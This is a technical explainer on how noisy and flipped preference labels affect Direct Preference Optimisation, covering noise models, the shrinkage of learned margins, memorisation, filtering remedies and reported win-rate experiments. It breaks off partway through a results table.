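# Noisy and Flipped Preference Labels in Direct Preference Optimisation: Label Smoothing and Robust Losses

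## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the kinds of label noise

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking one response in each pair as better. Training raises the probability of the response labelled better relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it.

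The DPO loss treats every label as correct, but some are wrong, a problem researchers call label noise. Annotators misread, hurry or apply a bad rule, and developers also take labels from other models, which make errors too. All the remedies rest on some assumption about how the wrong labels arise.

### How a preference pair comes about

Developers usually start from a model that has been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They sample two responses to a prompt x and show both to an annotator, who picks one. A preference pair consists of the prompt x, the response y_w labelled as preferred and the response y_l labelled as rejected. Many teams instead reuse public datasets such as Anthropic-HH, which contains dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply, or TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts.

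Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, three to five people score each response from 1 to 5, and in MultiPref, four people compare the two responses on a five-point scale. Basic DPO uses only which response in each pair was preferred and discards the rest.

The standard account of where a label comes from is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for its quality, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

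P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives P = 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Under this model, some labels will therefore go to the response with the lower reward even when nobody makes a mistake.

### From reward to loss

RLHF looks for a model π that earns high reward without moving far from its starting point. In symbols, it maximises

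E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of π's probability to π_ref's over responses drawn from π, and it grows as π moves away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

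Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, works through the algebra that leads from this objective to DPO. In outline:

1. The objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a normalising sum Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Z(x) runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
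3. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses share the prompt, both carry the same β log Z(x), and the term cancels.
4. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label that contains only the trained model and the reference model. Training maximises the probability of the labels in the data.

The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. The margin m is the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l, and the DPO loss for one pair is

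loss = −log σ(m)

Suppose β = 0.1. The reference model gives y_w a log probability of −50 and the model in training gives it −45, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. For y_l the log probabilities are −60 and −62, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The margin m is then 0.7, σ(0.7) is 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every pair has m = 0 and a loss of 0.69.

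Reversing the label and leaving everything else unchanged makes the margin −0.7 and the loss 1.10. The gradient weight, which multiplies the pair's update and equals σ(−m), rises from 0.33 to 0.67. In this example, a label that contradicts the model therefore gets about twice the weight of one that agrees with it. This is sensible if the label is right and the model is wrong, but it is also why DPO has trouble with flipped labels.

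Lambert explains that a large β keeps the model close to the reference, while a small β lets it deviate and over-optimise. He also points out that the loss depends only on the margin. Training can therefore lower the probability of the preferred response, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster.

### Four kinds of label noise

The simplest assumption is uniform random flips, where every label has the same probability η of being reversed. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this model in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call such data mislabelled. An annotator who occasionally hits the wrong key produces roughly this kind of noise. The model assumes that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on how hard the pair is to judge, so at η = 0.2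 an annotator would prefer gibberish to a sound answer one time in five.

Under stochastic noise, a label is more likely to be wrong when the two responses are close in quality. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) have the annotator choose the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the gap in true reward and γ is a temperature, with higher values making the choice more random. The annotator then chooses almost at random between two summaries of nearly equal quality, but rarely prefers a summary that invents facts to an accurate one. Im and Li use the same formula for what they call uncertain data.

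Labels from an imperfect reward model contain a different kind of error. The model's score is the true reward plus a random term, which Gao and colleagues draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation δ, and the summary with the higher score is labelled as preferred. If the model overrates the worse of two summaries by more than the true difference in reward, the label is flipped.

The table gives the chance of a reversed label under each assumption, computed from these definitions with η = 0.2, γ = 1 and δ = 1.

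| Gap in true reward | Uniform flips | Stochastic noise | Gaussian error on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart from a single pass over the data, but repeated labelling of the same pairs can distinguish them. A person who wavers between two close summaries may choose differently the next day, so more labels help, but a fixed reward model repeats its mistake on every query.

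Recent evidence is mixed on whether people err more on close pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) took pairs from HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset with graded judgements, held back one annotator at a time and kept the cases in which all the others agreed on a direction. The held-back annotator agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. The difference is small but larger than sampling error would explain, and the selection had already removed the pairs on which the other annotators split. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found no such pattern in MultiPref, where the majority labels of experts and crowd workers differed on 48% to 51% of comparisons, regardless of how close the two models were in quality. That is a weaker test, since a strong model can still give a poor answer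 to a given prompt.

Instance-dependent noise is the most general assumption: the probability of a flip may depend on anything in the prompt and the two responses. Response length is the usual example. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives an Anthropic-HH pair in which a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The rejected reply suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number, while the preferred reply is longer and recommends an app for getting a jump-start. The paper also simulates an annotator who favours longer replies, by flipping labels to prefer them, and another who favours flattery.

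Flips of this kind do not average out over a large dataset because they all favour longer responses, so a model trained on them learns to prefer length. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation for a related reason, because a model can learn the structure in systematic variation whether or not it should.

Published noise rates rely on different definitions of noise. Gao and colleagues count any label that goes against the true reward as noise. At γ = 1 their stochastic annotator is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so even data that fit DPO's assumption perfectly would count as noisy. Liang and colleagues draw the clean label from the Bradley-Terry model and then apply the flip. The second definition is more useful for the losses that follow because it separates the variation among honest answers (P) from the errors added to them (η).

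### Wrong labels and divided annotators

A flipped label marks the worse response as the preferred one. In some pairs, it is clear which response is worse. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, manually reviewed part of Anthropic-HH and found a mislabelled pair in which a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The preferred reply talks about board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a walk on the beach and cooking together.

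In another of their examples, a user wants more things to do in San Diego. One reply suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shops and craft beer. A label favouring either reply would be correct, since people who like shopping and people who like Lego would choose differently.

Cases like San Diego seem to be the most common. Plain mislabelling accounted for 2% of the annotator disagreements in Yeh and colleagues' study. Another 28% involved subjective questions, 29% involved different criteria (such as preferring a direct answer or a clarifying question), and 37% involved different thresholds for a good enough response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view from two other datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. They found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or a vague prompt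 influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

These breakdowns rest on the researchers' own reading of small samples. Zhang and colleagues also allowed several causes per pair, so a disagreement "influenced by" taste may also involve an error. Faulty content in the responses, such as made-up facts, contributed to 14% of their MultiPref cases and 24% of their HelpSteer2 cases. An annotator who overlooks a made-up fact has made a mistake, which suggests that the 2% figure is too low to apply to other data.

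One binary label cannot separate the two situations. With uniform flips, the chance that a label names the first response is

(1 − η)P + η(1 − P)

If everyone truly prefers the first response (P = 1) and 30% of labels are flipped (η = 0.3), the probability that a label favours that response is 0.7. The probability is also 0.7 if 70% of people prefer it and no labels are flipped, or if P = 0.9 and η = 0.25. A single label is one draw from this probability, and even a thousand labels from different people would let us estimate only the probability, not P and η separately.

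Distinguishing them requires a different kind of data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow tests from survey research: asking the same person the same question later, rewording it, or changing the order of the options. Someone with a real preference should give the same answer each time, while someone who had none and picked a response because the form required it often will not. They acknowledge that the tests miss a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative", who will pass them all while answering a different question from the one intended.

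Forced choices produce some of these empty labels. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs for which their annotators agreed that both responses were bad. They attributed 39% of these pairs to harmful advice in both responses and 36% to false or irrelevant content in both. The original annotators could not reject both responses, so their labels for these pairs are close to random.

### What measured disagreement says about η

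Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier work. AI labellers, in the table, are language models prompted to judge the pair.

| Labeller | Dataset | Reported noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 19–37% |
| AI labellers | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI labellers | TL;DR | 22% |
| AI labellers | Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 22–36% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21.3–27% |
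| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 34.8% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |

Each figure is a rate of disagreement with a reference set of labels. For a reward model, the reference set is normally human choices held out from training, which also contain errors.

Jha's audit shows how much measured label noise depends on whose labels are treated as correct. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of the 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 where both groups were internally unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On a comparable part of MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts did so 8.5% of the time. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound because unanimous items are easier. Over the whole of MultiPref, the figure ranges from 2.5%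 to 29.8% depending on how ties within a group are broken, and the two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. The audit therefore does not give a single disagreement rate, let alone a flip rate.

The rate at which annotators disagree is not the same as η, even when it is measured well. If two annotators each err independently on 20% of pairs with a clear right answer, exactly one of them errs on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs, so their disagreement rate overstates the error rate by more than half. Liang and colleagues found agreement of 57% to 76% among people, language models and the original labels on TL;DR, and read this as roughly 25% to 45% noise. If every disagreement were an error, and errors were independent and equally common on both sides, the same agreement would imply an error rate of 14% to 31%. The rate is lower still if some disagreements reflect differences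 in taste. Two people drawn at random from a population that splits 80 to 20 on a pair also disagree 32% of the time, even when η is zero.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Two annotators can agree on the wrong label if both choose the worse reply because it is longer.

Re-labelling comes closer to measuring η. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, four annotators judged random pairs from Anthropic-HH without seeing the original labels, and could declare a tie. They found 13 wrong labels and 18 ties in one sample of 100, and 33 wrong labels and 8 ties in another from a different part of the dataset. Because the samples are small, the first count is compatible with a true error rate of about 8% to 21%, and the second with 25% to 43%. Two of the four annotators also co-wrote the paper.

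A cheaper way to estimate the noise rate is to train a reward model on the labels and count how many it contradicts. *RLTHF* (2025) did this and got 25% for Anthropic-HH and 20% for TL;DR. A reward model that has learned the annotators' preference for long replies will not contradict the labels that this preference produced, so the method misses systematic flips, which do not average out. Someone who needs one value of η for Anthropic-HH can find support for 13%, 25% or 33%.

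## How flipped labels change what DPO learns

On a flipped pair, a DPO training step pushes the model towards the worse response, often harder than a correct label pushes it towards the better one. The effect on the finished model depends on how much data there is and how long training runs.

### A single update

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, this gradient is

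−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket sets the direction of the step, which makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely, and the gradient weight σ(−m) sets the step's size. The table gives this weight for a model that already favours the better response, first with a correct label and then with a flipped one.

| Margin in favour of the better response | Weight if the label is right | Weight if the label is flipped |
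|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At a margin of 3, a flipped label gets 20 times the weight of a correct one. When labels are correct, this weighting concentrates training on the model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could make the language model degenerate, so removing the weight does not solve the problem.

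DPO weights each pair only by how strongly the model and the label disagree. If a model confidently ranks the board games reply from Anthropic-HH below the other reply, DPO gives that mislabelled pair almost full weight, just as it would if the label were right and the model had misunderstood the request. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that strong disagreement is often a sign of a doubtful label, so DPO's weighting can amplify noise. They accept that the same weighting may help on clean data.

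The amplification grows as training succeeds. At the start every margin is zero, so if 20% of labels are flipped, they supply 20% of the total gradient weight. Once the model favours the better response by a margin of 3 on every pair, they supply 83%. Updates from different pairs can cancel, so this does not mean that flipped labels determine 83% of what the model learns.

### The optimum with unlimited data

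Suppose many annotators label the same two responses, all of them prefer the first, and 20% of the labels are flipped. Each correct label pushes the margin m up with weight σ(−m), and each flipped label pushes it down with weight σ(m). The margin stops changing when 0.8 · σ(−m) = 0.2 · σ(m), which happens at m = log 4, or about 1.39. At that margin, each flipped label has four times the weight of a correct one, which offsets there being four times as many correct labels.

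Theorem 3.2 of Liang and colleagues covers the general case, in which honest annotators may also differ. The derivation is short:

1. Let q be the probability that a label names the first response. The earlier formula for uniform flips, (1 − η)P + η(1 − P), rearranges to q = η + (1 − 2η)P.
2. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model implicitly assigns to the first response being preferred. The average loss over many labels is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).
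3. The derivative of this loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is negative below p = q and positive above it, so the minimum is at p = q.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO therefore learns η + (1 − 2η)P instead of P. Subtracting one half from both sides of p = η + (1 − 2η)P makes the effect easier to see:

p − ½ = (1 − 2η)(P − ½)

Flips shrink the distance between every preference probability and 0.5 by the same factor, 1 − 2η. If P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the factor is 0.6 and the learned probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The margin falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) describe this in *Provably Robust DPO* as a bias in the log-odds, which the margin estimates.

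| P | Margin at η = 0 | Margin at η = 0.2 | Margin at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Label flips move every preference probability toward 1/2 by the same factor, but they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. At η = 0.2, a pair with P = 0.6 keeps 60% of its margin, while a pair with P = 0.99 keeps 29%. No margin can exceed log((1 − η)/η), the 1.39 found above. The model therefore loses much of the distinction between a response that most people prefer and one that nearly everyone prefers, for instance because the alternative invents facts.

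The model still learns the correct order of the two responses as long as η is below one half, because 1 − 2η is then positive. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the model learns the reverse order. The shrinkage would not hurt a classifier that only has to choose the better response, but a language model generates text by sampling, so the strength of the preference can matter too.

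How much this shrinkage of the margin matters depends on β. To reach a margin m, the model must multiply the odds of the first response against the second by e^(m/β), relative to the reference model. Take the pair with P = 0.9 and suppose that the reference model gives both responses the same probability. With β = 0.5, the value Liang and colleagues found best for summarisation, a model trained on clean labels produces the better response about 81 times for each time it produces the worse one. With 20% of labels flipped, that ratio falls to about 8 to 1. With β = 0.1, their best value for dialogue, the ratio is billions to one on clean labels and about 35,000 to one with the flips. At small β, shrinkage alone therefore does little damage on pairs with a clear preference.

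Flipped labels keep the model closer to the reference, as a larger β would. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the model moves as far from the reference on the P = 0.9 pair as it would on clean labels with β = 0.21. The equivalent value is 0.17 for P = 0.6 and 0.34 for P = 0.99. Because the equivalent value differs between pairs, no single lower β can undo the shrinkage on all of them.

The theorem relies on two conditions. The first is that the model can fit each pair separately. When a dataset compares several responses to the same prompt, DPO's margin for A over C must equal the sum of its margins for A over B and B over C. Suppose that A wins 90% of honest comparisons with B, and B wins 90% with C. With 20% of labels flipped, the best margin for each of those pairs is 1.05, but the best margin for A over C is 1.34, well below the sum of 2.09. No DPO model can match all three. Data that fit the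 Bradley-Terry model therefore no longer fit it after uniform flips.

The other, more important condition is that the flip rate is uniform across pairs. Suppose that the longer response is the worse one in a quarter of pairs, that annotators wrongly choose it in 80% of those pairs, and that they make no other mistakes. The overall flip rate is 20%, which would preserve the ranking if it were uniform. Within that quarter, however, the flip rate is 80%, so the model learns a probability of 0.2 for the better response. More data of the same kind would reinforce the wrong order.

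### Finite data and memorisation

Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair, so no correct labels on the same two responses offset a flipped one. The optimum derived above therefore no longer minimises the training loss.

For a pair with one label, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows. It is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and no finite margin minimises it. A model flexible enough to treat each pair separately can therefore keep reducing its training loss by widening every margin, including those of flipped pairs. This is called memorisation, because the model fits the label of a particular pair even though the rest of the data point the other way.

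The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not prevent this. It appears in the DPO loss only as the factor β inside the margin, and β does not limit how large the margin can get. With β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the log odds between the two responses to change by 30, which multiplies the odds by about ten trillion. If each response is 150 tokens long, this requires changing each token's probability by roughly 10%, which a large model can easily do.

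On a flipped pair, all of this movement is in the wrong direction. If much of it comes from making the better response less likely, the lost probability may go to text that no annotator has judged. The damage can also affect other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that learns to favour the board games reply may become slightly more likely to ignore what other users ask for.

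Stopping early limits the harm from flipped labels because the model usually learns shared patterns faster than individual exceptions. If most labels favour replies that answer the question, their updates add up and the model learns this preference quickly. Random flips have no common direction, so their updates partly cancel, and fitting them takes repeated steps on particular pairs. As the correctly labelled pairs gain margin, their weight falls, and the flipped pairs make up a growing share of the remaining gradient. A run that ends before this happens keeps most of the shared pattern, but it also leaves some difficult, correctly labelled pairs unlearned. Early stopping does little against systematic flips, such as those that favour long replies, because the model can learn their pattern early.

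Liang and colleagues give some evidence for this account. They trained two models with DPO on TL;DR after flipping some of the labels, then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human-preferred ones on 500 test posts. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass over the data and 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B went from 42.4% to 39.2%, whereas without added flips it improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second passes. With 500 posts, only Mistral's drop is clearly larger than sampling error. The losses of flipped and correctly labelled training pairs also moved closer together during training, which would be expected if the model was memorising the flipped ones.

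A trial by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also supports stopping early, but its results are harder to explain by memorisation. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400, and 0.88 from step 600 until training ended at step 1,000. With clean labels, it was 0.99 throughout.

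At 16 pairs per step, the model had trained on only 6,400 pairs by step 400, which is less than one full pass, so no pair had been repeated. Individual reviews did recur, because each prompt had four reviews, which formed up to six pairs. But memorisation that grows with training would not explain why the reward recovered after step 400.

### Why the loss is a poor detector of flipped pairs

An obvious remedy is to train for a while, sort the pairs by their loss and discard those with the highest. This works if flipped pairs have higher losses than correctly labelled ones. Theorem 3.3 of Liang and colleagues gives a condition under which DPO guarantees that a given flipped pair has a higher loss than a given correctly labelled pair.

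At the noisy optimum, the model gives the correct label of the first pair a probability of q₁ = η + (1 − 2η)P₁, where P₁ is the clean probability of that label. For the second pair, let P₂ be the clean probability of the correct label. The flipped label then gets only 1 − q₂. A model that has not finished training may differ from these values by some amount on each pair. In the worst case, the first probability is too low and the second too high. The correctly labelled pair is still certain to have the lower loss only if this error is smaller than

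½(1 − 2η)(P₁ + P₂ − 1)

In their example, η = 30% and both clean probabilities are 60%. The optimum assigns 54% probability to the correct label and 46% to the flipped one, so the model must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum on both pairs. They consider this hard for a model still in training.

The requirement is much easier to meet for clear preferences. With P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the tolerance is 24 points. When the two clean probabilities are equal, the tolerance equals the distance between the optimum and the untrained model, which gives every pair 50%. A model that is most of the way to the optimum on clear pairs can therefore tell many of their flipped labels from correct ones. On close pairs, the small errors in any training run are enough to reverse the order.

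Failing to detect a flipped label also does less harm when the pair is close. If 60% of honest annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, the loss cannot distinguish an honest minority label from a flipped one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every clean label matches the majority's choice, although the proof of the shrinkage formula draws clean labels at random according to P.

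In practice, DPO's loss only weakly separates flipped pairs from unaltered ones. When Liang and colleagues selected the 20% of TL;DR training pairs with the highest loss under DPO-trained Llama-2-7B, about 34% were flipped, compared with 60% when they used their proposed loss. Discarding the pairs selected with DPO would have removed about two unaltered pairs for every flipped one. Training longer before sorting the pairs does not solve this, because the loss on flipped pairs also falls as the model memorises them.

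### When noisy labels still give the right ranking

Large datasets with many wrong labels can still produce a good ranking. Im and Li prove a bound that explains when this happens, for DPO and several related losses. They analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, so the result applies before memorisation becomes serious.

The setting is much simpler than a real training run. Each prompt is represented by its embedding, the output vector of the model's last hidden layer, scaled to length 1. The embeddings form two clusters of equal size on a sphere, each following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve for directions. All prompts in one cluster have the same preferred answer, a single token, and prompts in the other cluster have the opposite preference. Training changes only the last layer and is modelled in continuous time. Every label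 has the same probability η of being flipped.

The result depends on the number of pairs N, the number of dimensions d and how tightly each cluster is concentrated, written here as k. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

C · exp(−d k² / (5(2 + k)))

for some constant C, provided that η stays below one half by a margin of order ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N / N). The flip rate does not appear in the bound on the error. As long as η is below the threshold, the guarantee is as good as for clean labels, and with more data the threshold moves closer to one half.

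This happens because every margin starts at zero, so the first update gives every pair the same weight and follows the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Uniform flips mix the groups, which shortens this difference by the factor 1 − 2η, as in the shrinkage formula, but on average leaves its direction unchanged. That direction determines the model's boundary between the two kinds of prompt. Chance variation in a finite sample does turn the boundary, but the limit on training time keeps it from drifting far after the first update.

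If the clusters are tight and far apart, a slightly turned boundary still separates them, and almost every new prompt falls on the right side. If they overlap, many prompts lie close to the boundary, and even a small turn puts some of them on the wrong side, so the model needs more data to learn a more accurate direction. Im and Li find that N must then grow at least in proportion to 1/(k²(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, this means 2.8 times as many pairs at η = 0.2, 6.25 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. Making the clusters half as concentrated quadruples the requirement.

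Near η = 0.5, the expected error rises roughly linearly towards one half. This is because reversing every label in the dataset reverses every ranking the model learns, so the errors at flip rates η and 1 − η always add up to one.

The bound is more useful for explaining the pattern than for calculating numbers. Its formal version requires an angle of more than 157 degrees between the cluster centres. Combined with another condition, this requires N to exceed about 26 billion, far more pairs than any preference dataset contains. The qualitative pattern may hold much more widely, and Im and Li report similar trends when they train all layers of real models. They suggest checking how well a model's embeddings separate the two kinds of preference before choosing a loss, because the same data can be well separated in one model and poorly separated in another.

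The bound also concerns only whether the model ranks a pair correctly, so a model can satisfy it even when flips have halved its margins. Im and Li expect the bound to extend to pairs with different flip rates, with the average rate in place of η. That seems right only if the flips are unrelated to the embeddings. If annotators favour long replies and the embeddings reflect length, their flips rotate the boundary as well as shrink the difference between the groups, and more data will not correct the rotation.

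## How much noisy labels harm the trained model

Researchers measure how much noisy labels worsen a finished model's writing by reversing a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, training on the result and comparing the models. They need these experiments because the formulas for margins and ranking errors do not show the size of the effect. In most of the experiments, ordinary DPO gets worse as the share of flipped labels rises, but the drop in win rate from flipping 20% of the labels ranges from zero to about 14 points.

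### Win rate and the noise rate

Gao and colleagues published an early systematic experiment in 2024, using models that are small by current standards. They fine-tuned one copy of T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, to summarise TL;DR posts and another to answer in the helpfulness dialogues of Anthropic-HH. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote eight responses, which the researchers randomly grouped into four pairs.

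Gao and colleagues used a larger model, T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, as the gold reward model. They trained it on human preferences for each task and treated its scores as the truth. They used these scores to determine the correct label for every pair and to calculate the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the DPO-trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's.

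They added uniform flips, stochastic noise and Gaussian error on the reward, adjusting each to produce the same share of wrong labels, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points. For stochastic noise, a 20% noise rate required a temperature of 0.9 on TL;DR, and a 30% rate required 1.06 on the Anthropic data. At a temperature of 1, where the labels fit DPO's assumption, the noise rate would be slightly more than 20% on TL;DR and almost 30% on the Anthropic data.

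Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won on fewer than half, so training had made it worse.

The shrinkage formula predicts this acceleration. Under uniform flips in this experiment, every clean label marks the better response, so P = 1 and the best margin is log((1 − η)/η). If the starting model is equally likely to write either response in a pair and β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, a model at the optimum would choose the better response 99% of the time at η = 0.1, 94% at 0.2, 84% at 0.3, 69% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. Each additional ten points of noise lowers these percentages by more than the last, as it does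 the win rates, though the two measures are not the same.

The harm at 50% must have another cause, because the starting model is already the optimum for random labels. A finite set of random labels contains chance patterns, and a model that fits them changes in ways unrelated to quality. This probably explains why the win rate fell below one half.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at equal rates. This is somewhat surprising, because stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly flip the labels of pairs of similar quality, where a mistake seems less harmful. The metric may partly explain the result, because it counts a response that is only slightly better than the starting model's as a full win. An error about a small difference in quality can therefore matter as much as an error about a large one.

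### Stronger regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues also tested ordinary remedies for noisy labels. Raising β did not reduce the damage, and on TL;DR it sometimes made the results worse under uniform and stochastic noise. Flips already act much like a larger β, so raising β weakens the effect of the labels further.

Dropout disables random parts of the network during training, which usually makes memorisation harder. The main experiment used a dropout rate of 10%, and higher rates significantly reduced the win rate.

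Discarding data worked better, but only for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence σ(Δ) for each pair, where Δ is the gap in gold reward between the better and the worse response. They trained only on pairs whose confidence exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, for example, keeps pairs with a gap of at least 1.39.

That threshold removed more than half of the pairs, yet it improved the win rate on both tasks at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that the results got worse. Filtering did not help against uniform flips at any threshold.

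Filtering by the gap works only if the wrong labels are concentrated among close pairs. Stochastic and Gaussian noise concentrate them there, so discarding close pairs removes mostly unreliable labels. Uniform flips are equally common at every gap, so filtering leaves a smaller dataset with the same noise rate. Gao and colleagues found this when they counted the remaining wrong labels.

The filter also used the gold reward model that had defined the correct labels, which no developer would have. With that model, a developer could simply check every label and correct all the flips, including the uniform ones. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the reward gap with a model trained on noisy labels, which would sometimes give a large gap in favour of the wrong response. The reported gains therefore probably overstate what this kind of filtering can achieve.

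### Ranking accuracy on clearer preferences

Im and Li measured how often a trained model ranks a new pair correctly, an easier task than writing a better response. They trained all layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that someone with a particular trait would or would not endorse. They chose these datasets because the original labels are cleaner than those of Anthropic-HH, so the share of labels they flipped should be close to the total share of wrong labels.

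One trait is a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other. The other is a desire to remove safety precautions. The model separates statements for and against the first trait much more clearly. Their average embeddings are 18.3 units apart, compared with 5.1 for the second trait.

For each trait, Im and Li flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, trained for two passes over the data, tested on the held-out 10% of statements and averaged the results over ten runs. On acausal trades, accuracy changed little until the flip rate was high, then fell steeply. On safety precautions, the decline soon became nearly linear. Accuracy followed similar patterns when they used stochastic noise instead of uniform flips.

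Repeat runs with IPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern. These two relatives of DPO replace −log σ(m) with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively, so the pattern does not depend on the shape of the DPO loss.

With the same data, noise can harm some models more than others. On both traits, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worst and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, did best. Models that separate the statements better ranked higher. For safety precautions, the distances are 3.3 for the 3B model, 5.1 for the 8B model and 7.2 for the Instruct version. Three models are too few to show whether size itself matters, but the Instruct version did better than the ordinary 8B model, which has the same number of parameters.

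In a simulation with artificial embeddings, Im and Li varied the amount of data and the tightness of the clusters separately. More data and tighter clusters each made accuracy more robust to flipped labels, as their bound predicts.

### Win rates on other tasks and models

Experiments that judge written responses show larger losses at moderate flip rates. Liang and colleagues trained GPT-J-6B on TL;DR and Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, then used Alibaba's language model Qwen-Max to compare the results with the starting models. *TUR-DPO* (2026) includes a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4-rated responses to varied instructions. They compared the result with a model trained with DPO on the unaltered labels, so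 the expected win rate without flips is 50%.

The table gives the win rates of ordinary DPO, in per cent. The opponents differ, so only the changes within a column are comparable.

| Labels flipped | TL;DR, GPT-J-6B | Anthropic-HH, Pythia-2.8B | GSM8K | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 58.6 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 45.9 |
| 20% | 58.9 | 61.2 | 47.6 | 41.7 |
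| 30% | 50.7 | 60.9 | 42.1 | 34.5 |
| 40% | 46.7 | 59.2 | – | – |

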